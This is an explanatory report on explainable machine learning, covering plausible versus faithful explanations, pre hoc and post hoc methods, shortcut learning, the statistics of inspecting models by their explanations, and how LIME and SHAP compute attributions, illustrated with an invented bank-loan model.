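# Judging machine learning models by their explanations: manual inspection, and explanations fixed before or produced after training

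## What it means to explain a trained model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to give people understandable reasons for what a model does. An explanation can be as simple as a photograph with one region highlighted, or as complete as a whole model short enough to read in a minute. People often use explanations as a common-sense check, asking whether a sensible person would accept the model's apparent reasons. How useful this check is depends on where the reasons come from, especially whether someone fixed them before the model was trained or worked them out afterwards.

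### Models, test scores and shortcuts

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that turns an input into a prediction using numbers, called parameters, whose values come from earlier data. Training, or fitting, sets those values. Newton's law of gravitation and a neural network are both models under this definition, although the law has one parameter and a large network has billions.

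Take an imaginary bank with records of 10,000 past loans. For each loan the bank knows the borrower's income, existing debt and postcode, and whether the borrower repaid. It fits a model to these records and gets the following rule:

score = income − debt − 30 × N

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and N is 1 for a postcode in the north of the city and 0 for any other. The bank lends to anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and debts of £5,000 scores 35 and gets the loan if they live outside the north, but scores 5 and doesn't get it if they live in the north.

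To find out how good such a rule is, practitioners split their data at random before training. They fit the model to one part, the training set, and count how often it is right on the other, the test set. If the bank sets aside 2,000 loans for testing and the rule correctly predicts the outcome of 1,800, its test accuracy is 90%. This procedure catches overfitting, where a rule works only on the training examples. But a random split also makes the two sets resemble each other, so any quirk of the records will be in both.

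Suppose the bank's northern branch spent several years selling a loan, since withdrawn, at an interest rate so high that many customers defaulted. A northern postcode then predicts default in both the training set and the test set, but it doesn't help predict whether a northerner who borrows today on ordinary terms will repay. The rule still scores 90% on the test set while turning away good customers.

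The postcode is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the available data but is unrelated to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but no better than guessing once position was controlled for. At least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have passed the first test, and no amount of testing on pictures of the same kind can distinguish them.

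Geirhos and colleagues also describe the problem in a practical application. A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

One remedy is to test on data that deliberately differ from the training data, but this works only if someone suspects the right difference. Pictures with the sizes of the shapes scrambled would expose the pixel-counting rule but not the rule based on position. Explanations might reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test for, by showing what the model's outputs depend on. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) treats the demand for explanations as a sign that test scores don't capture everything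 people want from a model.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The fault in the bank's rule is easy to see because the rule has a term for postcode. If the bank instead trained a neural network on the same three inputs, the network could give nearly the same answers, with the penalty for northern postcodes spread across thousands of parameters and visible in none of them. The network would be a black box, a model whose workings a person cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Even the three-term rule is a black box to an applicant if the bank refuses to publish it.

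An explanation is an account of why a model gives its outputs. As Rudin notes, it describes the model rather than the world. "The model penalises northern postcodes" can be a correct explanation even though living in the north has nothing to do with repaying a loan.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two desirable qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

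Suppose the bank refuses the northern applicant, who has £40,000 of income and £5,000 of debt, and its letter gives too much debt as the reason. This explanation is plausible because lenders do refuse people for their debts. But it is unfaithful, because paying off all the debt would only raise the score from 5 to 10, and the bank would still refuse. Ordinary engineering can produce such explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, that produces a sentence to go with each of a model's decisions. Its training rewards sentences that resemble human reasons, but doesn't guarantee that they reflect how the model reached its output.

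A letter that gave the applicant's postcode as the reason would be faithful, but most readers would find it absurd. *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) recounts the best-known real case of this kind, in which researchers fitted a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The model was a sum of separate terms that the researchers could inspect one at a time, and the term for asthma lowered the predicted risk, although doctors know that asthma raises it. The patients with asthma in the records had received such aggressive treatment that fewer of them died. The asthma term was an exact account of the model but made no medical sense, which exposed the error and meant the researchers could correct it before a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit.

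In both examples the reader can compare the explanation with the model's formula. An inspector, meaning a person who judges a model by looking at an explanation, usually has no formula, but can directly judge whether the explanation is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible interpretation as one that is convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation is faithful. So a strange explanation is good evidence of a strange model, and a reassuring explanation of a sound one, only if there is a separate reason to think the explanation is faithful. The danger is greater when the explanation is reassuring. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who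 sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that in this situation a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with fidelity, which is how closely a simple stand-in model's outputs match those of the original. Rudin illustrates the difference with models that predict rearrest. Most of them use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data, a stand-in could predict arrest from race and still agree with the original most of the time. It would have fairly high fidelity but be wrong about what the original computes.

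Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, since any explanation that simplifies a model leaves something out, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. That seems right for complicated models, but the bank's three-term rule is simple enough to serve as its own explanation.

### Before training or after it

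The bank can use pre hoc explanations, whose form or content it settles before training, or post hoc explanations, which it produces afterwards. For a pre hoc explanation, it can require the model to be a short sum of terms, so that a loan officer can read it whatever numbers the fitting produces. Or it can train a network with a penalty whenever the output changes with the postcode. For a post hoc explanation, the bank trains whatever model predicts best and then applies a tool to it. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools of this type, change the inputs, measure how the output changes, and score each input by its apparent influence.

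The timing matters because a post hoc method leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but its explanation is separate from the model and may not match it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) describes roughly this trade-off, in which methods applied after training may compromise faithfulness, while those applied at design time improve it but can harm accuracy. Researchers dispute how often design-time methods harm accuracy, and Rudin calls the supposed necessity of the trade-off a myth.

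Two older classifications cut the field in nearly the same place. Lipton separates transparency, which answers the question of how the model works, from post hoc explanation, which answers the question of what else the model can tell us. Transparency comes at three levels:

- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. With the bank's rule this takes a few seconds.
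- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as the 30-point penalty for a northern postcode does.
- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution; for modern deep networks there is no such guarantee.

Lipton does not think that using a simple type of model guarantees any of this. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model's other inputs include signs of old age or infancy. Post hoc explanations include verbal justifications, highlighted images and comparisons with similar cases. People can explain themselves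 only in this way, and the process by which they make a decision may differ from the process by which they explain it.

Murdoch and colleagues sort interpretability methods by the stage of work at which they apply. Model-based methods apply when an analyst chooses and fits a model, and post hoc methods apply when the analyst studies the fitted model. Murdoch and colleagues also distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Descriptive accuracy is closely related to faithfulness. Decisions at the modelling stage can change both kinds of accuracy, often in opposite directions. After training, predictive accuracy is fixed and the analyst can improve only descriptive accuracy.

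The two schemes agree on most methods, but not all. Tracing the computation inside a trained network addresses Lipton's question about how the model works, but it takes place at the stage Murdoch and colleagues call post hoc.

### The dispute over words

"Pre hoc" is less common than the overlapping labels "ante hoc", "intrinsic" and "by design". Some researchers use it only for one technique, in which a readable model is trained first and then guides the training of a black box. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, collect definitions from thirteen publications, one of which treats ante hoc explainability and intrinsic interpretability as the same thing. Mumuni and Mumuni object to equating the two. A small decision tree is readable as it stands, whereas a neural network becomes explainable at design time only if features are deliberately added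 for that purpose.

Some of the disagreement is about which event an explanation must come before or after. In *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), an explanation is ante hoc or post hoc relative to the event it explains. By that definition, a loan officer who reads the three-term rule aloud to a refused applicant is giving a post hoc explanation, even though the bank chose the form of the rule before training. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) likewise describes post hoc explanations as coming after the model's decision. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) adds an intermediate class, "in-hoc", which includes Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the important regions of an image by working backwards through the network. Relative to training, Grad-CAM is post hoc, because it needs a trained network.

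Other definitions do not depend on when the explanation is produced. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a method intrinsic if its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls an explanation "introspective" if it came from the process that produced the decision, and "post-hoc rationalisation" if it did not. These tests are closer than timing to what an inspector needs to know, because a designer could install a readable component before training and still end up with a model whose output hardly depends on it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge mixed designs in which some information bypasses the readable part, and count them as intrinsic with a partial loss of fidelity.

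Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" even less consistently. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models of restricted form and uses "explainable" for black boxes with a second model attached. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns whether that structure can be connected to existing scientific knowledge. Murdoch and colleagues put both words under one heading. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen practitioners and researchers for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. Seven regarded the terms as interchangeable, although ten tied interpretability to a model's inner workings. The sample is small, but Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that usage in the literature is still inconsistent.

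Lipton recommends that anyone who claims interpretability first define it. In this report, "post hoc" means produced from a finished model, and "pre hoc" means fixed before or during training, with "ante hoc" and "by design" as synonyms. "Inherently interpretable" is narrower than "pre hoc" and applies only to a model whose own workings a person can read as the explanation. "Explanation" covers all of these, whether or not the account is faithful.

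## How people use an explanation to judge whether a model is reasonable

Inspectors follow much the same steps whichever kind of explanation they have. They choose some cases, get an explanation for each, compare the explanations with what a sensible person would expect, and decide whether the model is reasonable. The developers then deploy, repair or drop the model. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge is common, and 44.1% of the practitioners in a 2026 survey did so. Mistakes can happen at every step, and early ones are hard to notice later.

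### Choosing cases and obtaining explanations

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. One explanation may be enough to judge a single prediction. Judging the model takes several, and nobody has time to read thousands. An inspector who picks cases at random can easily miss a rare fault. If a shortcut decides 5% of a model's predictions and the inspector looks at ten of them, the chance that none of the ten involves the shortcut is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

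Ribeiro and colleagues therefore let the explanations guide the choice. Their method, SP-LIME, first explains every case in a dataset. It gives each feature (for text, each word) an importance, which is the square root of the feature's total weight across all the explanations. Then it looks for the set of cases with the greatest coverage, within the number the inspector is willing to read:

coverage = the summed importance of every feature that appears in at least one chosen explanation

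A feature counts only once, so a second case with the same explanation adds nothing to the coverage. Finding the best set is too slow for large datasets, but repeatedly adding whichever case raises coverage most is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the maximum. A feature that matters in only a few cases gets a low importance, so the selected cases may not include it. No selection rule can pick a case that the dataset doesn't contain, such as a wolf on grass when every wolf in the dataset stands in snow.

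Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on people, using two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first, trained on the original posts, had a test accuracy of 94.0%. The second, trained after the researchers had deleted many words that they didn't expect to be useful elsewhere, had 88.6%. But the second did better on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, with an accuracy of 69.0% against 57.3%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of up to six words for each of six posts and said which classifier would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the right one, and noticeably better when SP-LIME had chosen the posts.

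Once the inspector has chosen the cases, the explanations need to describe the model correctly, and an explanation can be convincing without doing so. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024), which defends the use of opaque models in science, lists checks that developers can run. They can mask the features an explanation highlights and see whether the model's performance drops, or change one feature and compare the outputs. They can also add noise to the input to see whether the explanation stays the same, or run several explanation methods to see whether they agree.

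The bank's refusal letter, which gave the applicant's debt as the reason, would fail the second of these checks, because changing the postcode reverses the decision while clearing the debt does not. Changing the inputs gives better evidence than finding that several methods agree, because the methods may share a defect. Peters accepts that no single method is foolproof but argues that several together can give enough confidence.

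Even an accurate explanation tool may be unable to show a model's fault. LIME explains a model's prediction for an image by scoring patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tint covers the whole image. An inspector would see some highlighted patches and might make up a reason for them.

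### Comparing, deciding and repairing

People judge an explanation by comparing it with what they already know. Judging the newsgroup classifier required very little knowledge. Its explanations contained the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who reads English can see that these words have nothing to do with religion. Judging a model that predicts heart failure from a blood test would require medical knowledge.

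*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) argues that critics of post hoc explanation want it to reveal more of the model than this comparison requires. People judge a council's ban on tall buildings by the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members, without needing to know what happened in the members' brains. Similarly, Zerilli argues, a short account that treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals is often enough to judge its decisions. The account can be highly idealised, as long as an observer can use it to predict the system's outputs. Judging decisions this way requires already knowing the standards of the field, such as what counts as prudent lending or a fair sentence.

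Requiring an explanation to be brief seems right, but checking that it predicts the model's outputs is too weak a test for finding shortcuts. Rudin's stand-in for a rearrest model could pass this test while using race where the original used criminal history. An inspector who read the stand-in would then reject the original for using race when it doesn't. If instead the original used race and the stand-in used criminal history, the inspector would approve a model that does use race. The test would expose the difference only in cases that don't follow the usual correlation between race and criminal history, and there may be few of them.

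Judging a model this way also requires a threshold for how many odd explanations are acceptable, and there is no standard one. An inspector who finds one odd explanation among ten can treat it as an isolated error or as a sign of a general fault.

If people judge a model unreasonable, its developers may try to repair it. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to improve the worse newsgroup classifier by marking words that it shouldn't use. Each worker saw ten posts with ten words highlighted in each. The researchers deleted the marked words, retrained the classifier and passed the result to new workers. The first round produced 10 classifiers, the second 50 and the third 250. Each worker spent 3.6 minutes on a round, and accuracy on the separate web pages rose. When SP-LIME chose the posts, about 200 words were deleted along each sequence of retrained classifiers, and at least half of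 the workers had marked 174 of them.

A repair can also replace one shortcut with another. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the headers from the posts, the classifier used the names of people who posted often. If the bank deletes the postcode, a network with enough other inputs may reconstruct it from, say, the branch where the customer opened an account. Peters describes a loop in which developers measure each feature's influence, alter the features, retrain and measure again. This loop would catch a new shortcut only if the explanation tool can detect it. Otherwise, the developers will stop once the explanations look right, even if the model still uses the shortcut. The web pages in the newsgroup experiment guarded against this by providing a measure of success that didn't depend on the explanations.

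### The husky and wolf experiment

The best-known demonstration comes from the same paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier of wolves and huskies to see whether people would notice. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They used an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, to turn the photographs into numbers, then fitted a logistic regression model to those numbers. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

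The subjects were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had counted towards the prediction, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

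| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Many more students identified the fault after seeing the explanations, and explanations evidently can turn a vague suspicion into a specific diagnosis. But 17 of the 27 students already distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, and both of its mistakes suggested that it relied on snow. Every student also answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group did so without seeing explanations, so part of the change may come from being asked again. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small.

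The fault was also easy to spot, since snow is visible, has a name and is plainly not part of a wolf. The students judged only a bad classifier, so the experiment can't show how many of them might also have distrusted a good one after seeing its explanations.

### How much a passed inspection is worth

That missing number matters. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models are faulty because they use a shortcut, and the other 80 are sound. Inspection flags 60% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones, which is 12 faulty models and 8 sound ones. Of the 80 models that pass, 8 are faulty, so a model that passes has a 10% chance of being faulty, compared with 20% before inspection.

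If the explanations have no connection with the models, the inspector still finds some of them odd, but flags 10% of sound and faulty models alike. Then 2 faulty and 8 sound models fail. Of the 90 that pass, 18 are faulty, which is 20%, the same as without an inspection. The inspector may not be able to tell the two situations apart, because in both most models pass and a few look wrong.

In general, if a share *p* of models is faulty, and inspection flags a share *d* of the faulty ones and a share *a* of the sound ones, then

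share of passing models that are faulty = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

When *d* equals *a*, the inspection terms cancel and leave *p*. An inspection is therefore informative only if it flags faulty models more often than sound ones. In the husky and wolf experiment, 24 of the 27 students distrusted the bad classifier after seeing explanations, which gives a value for *d* but not for *a*.

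The result also depends on how common faults were before inspection. If 60 of the 100 models used shortcuts, the same inspector, who flags 60% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, would pass 24 faulty models and 36 sound ones. 40% of the models that passed would then be faulty.

### Seeing a rule and making sense of it

In these calculations an inspector either flags a model or doesn't. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in the law review article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, examine how a person gets from reading an explanation to that decision. They first distinguish two complaints about machine learning that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is *nonintuitive* when people can see the rule but can't think of a sensible reason why it would hold. They avoid the word "counterintuitive"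 because it describes a rule that contradicts what people expect, whereas a nonintuitive rule leaves them with nothing to reason from.

A model can be nonintuitive without being inscrutable. Selbst and Barocas cite a finding that employees who installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The rule has one input and is easy to apply, but it is unclear why it holds. An executive at the company involved suggested that such people are informed consumers who make active choices.

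Explanation tools address inscrutability by revealing a model's rule, or part of it, but the inspector must still decide whether the rule is justified. Selbst and Barocas argue that people make this decision by intuition, usually without admitting it. They think intuition has strengths, because a model has access only to its training data, while a person has a lifetime of other knowledge and can spot at once that snow isn't part of a wolf. Social scientists have long used a similar test, called face validity, when they distrust a measure that seems irrelevant to what it is supposed to measure.

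But people can make up a story to fit almost anything. Selbst and Barocas discovered this while writing about the huskies and wolves, when they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as compelling with the animals swapped. They also retell the experiment as though Ribeiro and colleagues had discovered the classifier's fault rather than planted it, a mistake that supports their point about how easily a good story replaces the facts.

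Intuition works best when a rule is obviously right or obviously wrong. Any doctor could see that the pneumonia model was wrong to treat asthma as protective. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had predicted a lower risk for patients with skin cancer instead. No doctor could readily explain that, but it would be a mistake to dismiss it as an accident of the data. Machine learning is also most valuable in cases like this, because it can find patterns that people would never have thought of.

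In practice, inspectors use a default for strange rules. Selbst and Barocas find that computer scientists tend to keep a strange rule unless it is clearly mistaken. Some legal scholars would instead reject any rule that nobody can give a sensible reason for, at least where a model disadvantages a protected group. Suppose that, among the 100 models, rejecting everything strange raises the share of faulty models flagged from 60% to 80%, but also raises the share of sound models flagged from 10% to 40%. Then 4 faulty models and 48 sound ones pass. The faulty share of the models that pass falls from 10% to about 8%, but 32 sound models are rejected instead of 8. That trade-off might be worthwhile for parole decisions but not for film recommendations.

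Selbst and Barocas would rather ask why the model has its rules, and look for the answer in records of what the developers were trying to predict, which data they collected, which alternatives they rejected and under what constraints. This would help the bank a good deal, because the explanation shows that the model penalises northern postcodes, but the bank needs the branch's history to find out why. But developers can record only what they know. The developers of the X-ray classifier in the previous section would have had no reason to write down that it could use a metal token on the scan.

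### What an explanation adds for someone who has the inputs

Selbst and Barocas describe intuition in words, while *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a mathematical account of what an explanation can contribute to a decision. It first shows that many explanations contribute nothing to an ideal reasoner's decision.

They set the problem up using decision theory. A person must choose an action *a* without knowing the true state of the world *s*, and a utility function *u*(*a*, *s*) scores the outcome. A loan officer, for instance, chooses whether to lend without knowing whether the applicant will repay. Before choosing, the person sees some information *V*. An ideal reasoner knows how often every state occurs with every possible piece of information, and so always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Averaged over all cases, the ideal reasoner's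 score is

R(*V*) = E[ maxₐ E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* ] ]

where E stands for an average. Nobody who sees only *V* can do better.

Let *x* be the applicant's details, *ŷ* the model's prediction and *z* the explanation. If a tool computes the explanation from the details and the prediction, then anyone who has *x* and *ŷ* could in principle work out *z*. Learning *z* can't change the probability of repayment that an ideal reasoner has already derived from the other two, so the best action stays the same and

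R(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = R(*x*, *ŷ*)

If the reasoner has all of the model's inputs, the prediction is redundant for the same reason. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers such an explanation assumes that its reader is less than ideal.

An explanation can help real readers, who don't know everything an ideal reasoner would. Suppose that 90% of people with the northern applicant's income and debts repay a loan on ordinary terms. An ideal reasoner knows this figure and lends. The loan officer doesn't know it and sees only a refusal. When an explanation attributes the refusal to the postcode, the officer thinks of the withdrawn loan, which they already know about, and overrules the model. The explanation helped the officer compare the model's use of the postcode with their own beliefs about postcodes, though it contained no new fact about the applicant.

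Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner who can benefit in this way. The first gets only a blurred version of the information in the inputs and may find the explanation easier to use. The second has the right beliefs but too little time or attention to act on them consistently, and can use the explanation to estimate whether the prediction is correct. A third kind, who has no beliefs about how the inputs relate to the outcome or how reliable the model is, gains nothing from the explanation because they have nothing to compare it with. They need a direct statement, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

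The redundancy result applies to someone using a known model to help decide a case, but an inspector is usually uncertain about the model itself. The northern applicant's refusal fits both the bank's rule and a rule that ignores postcodes and lends only when income exceeds debt by £40,000. Even an ideal reasoner can't tell from the refusal which rule is in use, but can tell from an explanation that correctly names the postcode. The explanation would be redundant only if the reasoner had the full model and could compute the explanation from it.

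Guo and colleagues also treat auditing as a decision problem. In a simple test, they trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments. The judge was a third language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. It saw a prompt, a model's continuation and descriptions of the internal features most active at the time, and had to decide which kind of comments the model was trained on. One or two feature descriptions didn't improve its accuracy, and five improved it by 4 percentage points. An ideal reasoner would have achieved nearly all the possible improvement with three. So the explanations were informative, but the judge failed to use most of the information in them. That problem calls for a different remedy than a bad explanation does. It is unclear how closely a language model's failures resemble a person's.

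Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier studies. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by at most 2 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to people being poor at spotting fake reviews unaided, whereas the explanations of product reviews added little to what people had already noticed.

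All of this measures an explanation against a fixed score, such as the share of loans repaid. A reader's comment on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* gives an example where other things matter too. A model correctly predicts that an applicant is less likely to repay, and the explanation is that the applicant is transgender and therefore has less job security. A loan officer might approve the loan for that reason, in which case the explanation has made the decision worse by the bank's measure. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover cases in which the score leaves out something people care about. "Reasonable" can mean accurate or fair, so an inspector may reject an accurate model because it is unfair.

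### A pattern that looks wrong and predicts well

Fairness aside, an inspector can be wrong to reject a model because its reasons look odd. For example, a classifier might examine microscope images for cancerous cells using two clusters of protein. Cluster A looks harmless even to a skilled oncologist, while cluster B is dark and looks like cancer. Yet A is the slightly better predictor, with an AUC of 0.99 against 0.989. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cancerous cell scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.) The two clusters appear together in 99.9999% of the cancers the classifier correctly detects.

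An explanation shows that the classifier gives A 51% of the weight and B 49%. The inspector finds B far more convincing and asks the developers to increase its weight. If they do, the classifier becomes slightly less accurate, and the only gain is an explanation that a person likes better. Few patients would accept that trade. In real projects, nobody knows how much making the explanation more agreeable reduces accuracy, so the loss could be far larger than 0.001.

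One reply is that the original classifier was explainable, since the developers can point to cluster A and show how often cells that contain it are cancerous. The inspector understands this explanation but dislikes it. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the classifier is nonintuitive but not inscrutable.

Inspection can also help guard against overfitting. Developers often try many models and keep the one with the best test score, so a lead of 0.001 may be luck. Insisting on features that make sense is one safeguard. The thought experiment rules out luck by assuming very thorough cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set and no patient's cells appear in both training and test sets. But cross-validation reuses the same records, so the bank's postcode would pass it. Similarly, if all the images came from one laboratory whose staining method happened to make cluster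 A easier to see, A would do well in every round and fail at the next hospital.

The inspector's unease is therefore a reason to collect more evidence. If each cluster is either present or absent, its AUC is the average of the share of cancerous cells that contain it and the share of healthy cells that don't. The clusters almost always appear together in cancerous cells, so the gap of 0.001 between their AUCs must come from healthy cells, where B raises about two more false alarms per 1,000 cells than A does. The developers should therefore collect healthy cells from other laboratories and count how often each cluster appears. If A still raises fewer false alarms and still appears in the cancerous cells, they should keep the classifier's weights, however harmless A looks. The same kind of test, run on recent loans, would show that the bank's use of the postcode is unjustified.

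## How explanations are computed after training, and where they fail

In the cancer example, the inspector knew how much weight the classifier gave to each cluster. Nobody can look up such weights in a large trained network, so a post hoc tool has to estimate them, either by running the model on chosen inputs or by calculating from its parameters. LIME, SHAP and gradient methods do this for one prediction at a time. Each produces a feature attribution, a list of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. They define "contributed" in different ways, and each definition relies on an assumption that can be false.

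### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME fits a simple stand-in model, or surrogate, and relies on it only near the case that needs explaining. It starts by making many variations of that case. It deletes random words from a text, greys out random patches of an image, or draws new values for the numbers in a loan application. It runs the black box *f* on every variation *z*, and then looks for the simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that minimises

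Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

The sum runs over the variations, and the weight π(*z*) is largest for those close to the original case. A common choice is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. The penalty Ω(*g*) keeps *g* short. The inspector sees the coefficients of *g*, for instance six words with a positive or negative number beside each.

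This works if the model is close to a straight line across the chosen width. Suppose the bank's network adds a point for every £1,000 of income up to £40,000 and takes off 0.2 points for every £1,000 above that. For an applicant who earns £50,000, a line fitted to the scores at incomes of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 thousand pounds, all weighted equally for simplicity, has a slope of −0.2, so income appears to count against the applicant. A line fitted in the same way to the scores at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 thousand has a slope of about +0.26, so income appears to count in the applicant's favour. Both lines are correct solutions to the fitting problem, and only the width differs. The wide line accounts for only 47% of the variation in its five scores, but an inspector couldn't see this poor fit from the coefficients alone.

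*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) collects earlier evidence of bad local fits. In one study, surrogate explanations pointed in the wrong direction in parts of a trivial problem. Other researchers found that some tools gave unstable explanations, while others gave explanations so stable that they missed the model's local behavior.

The variations can also be unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with grey holes in it. The model still gives an output for these, but nothing in training made that output sensible. Laugel and colleagues studied this problem in counterfactual explanations, which give a similar case that would have received a different answer. For example, the bank could tell its northern applicant that an income of £55,000 would have been enough. They trained a small random forest, a model that combines the votes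 of several decision trees, to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. It was 98% accurate on test data. They found a small pocket close to one of the points where the forest predicted the opposite class, although the pocket contained no training example of that class. A search for the nearest case with a different answer could easily end there.

One proposal is to accept a counterfactual only if a continuous path, along which the prediction stays the same, connects it to a correctly classified training example. Whether this filter is appropriate depends on the purpose of the explanation. A doctor who wants to learn about a disease gains nothing from a counterfactual in a region where no patient has been, but an inspector might want to know about it, because the model does behave that way and a future patient could fall in that region.

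### Dividing the output among the inputs

SHAP borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For a case with *d* inputs, let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set *S* keep the values they have in this case and the others vary as they do in the data. With nothing fixed, *v* is the model's overall average. With everything fixed, it is the prediction. The score of input *i* is

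φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In other words, someone reveals the inputs one at a time in a random order, and φᵢ is the average jump in the expected output when input *i* appears. The scores always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

For a weighted sum with independent inputs, the SHAP value of each input is its weight multiplied by how far the input is from its average. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns £45,000 and owes £10,000, and 20% of applicants live in the north. The average score under the three-term rule is then 45 − 10 − 6 = 29. For the northern applicant with £40,000 of income and £5,000 of debt, SHAP gives −5 for income, +5 for debt and −24 for the postcode. These add up to the whole drop from 29 to 5. The inspector sees one long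 bar and two short ones, which correctly show that the postcode lowered the score most.

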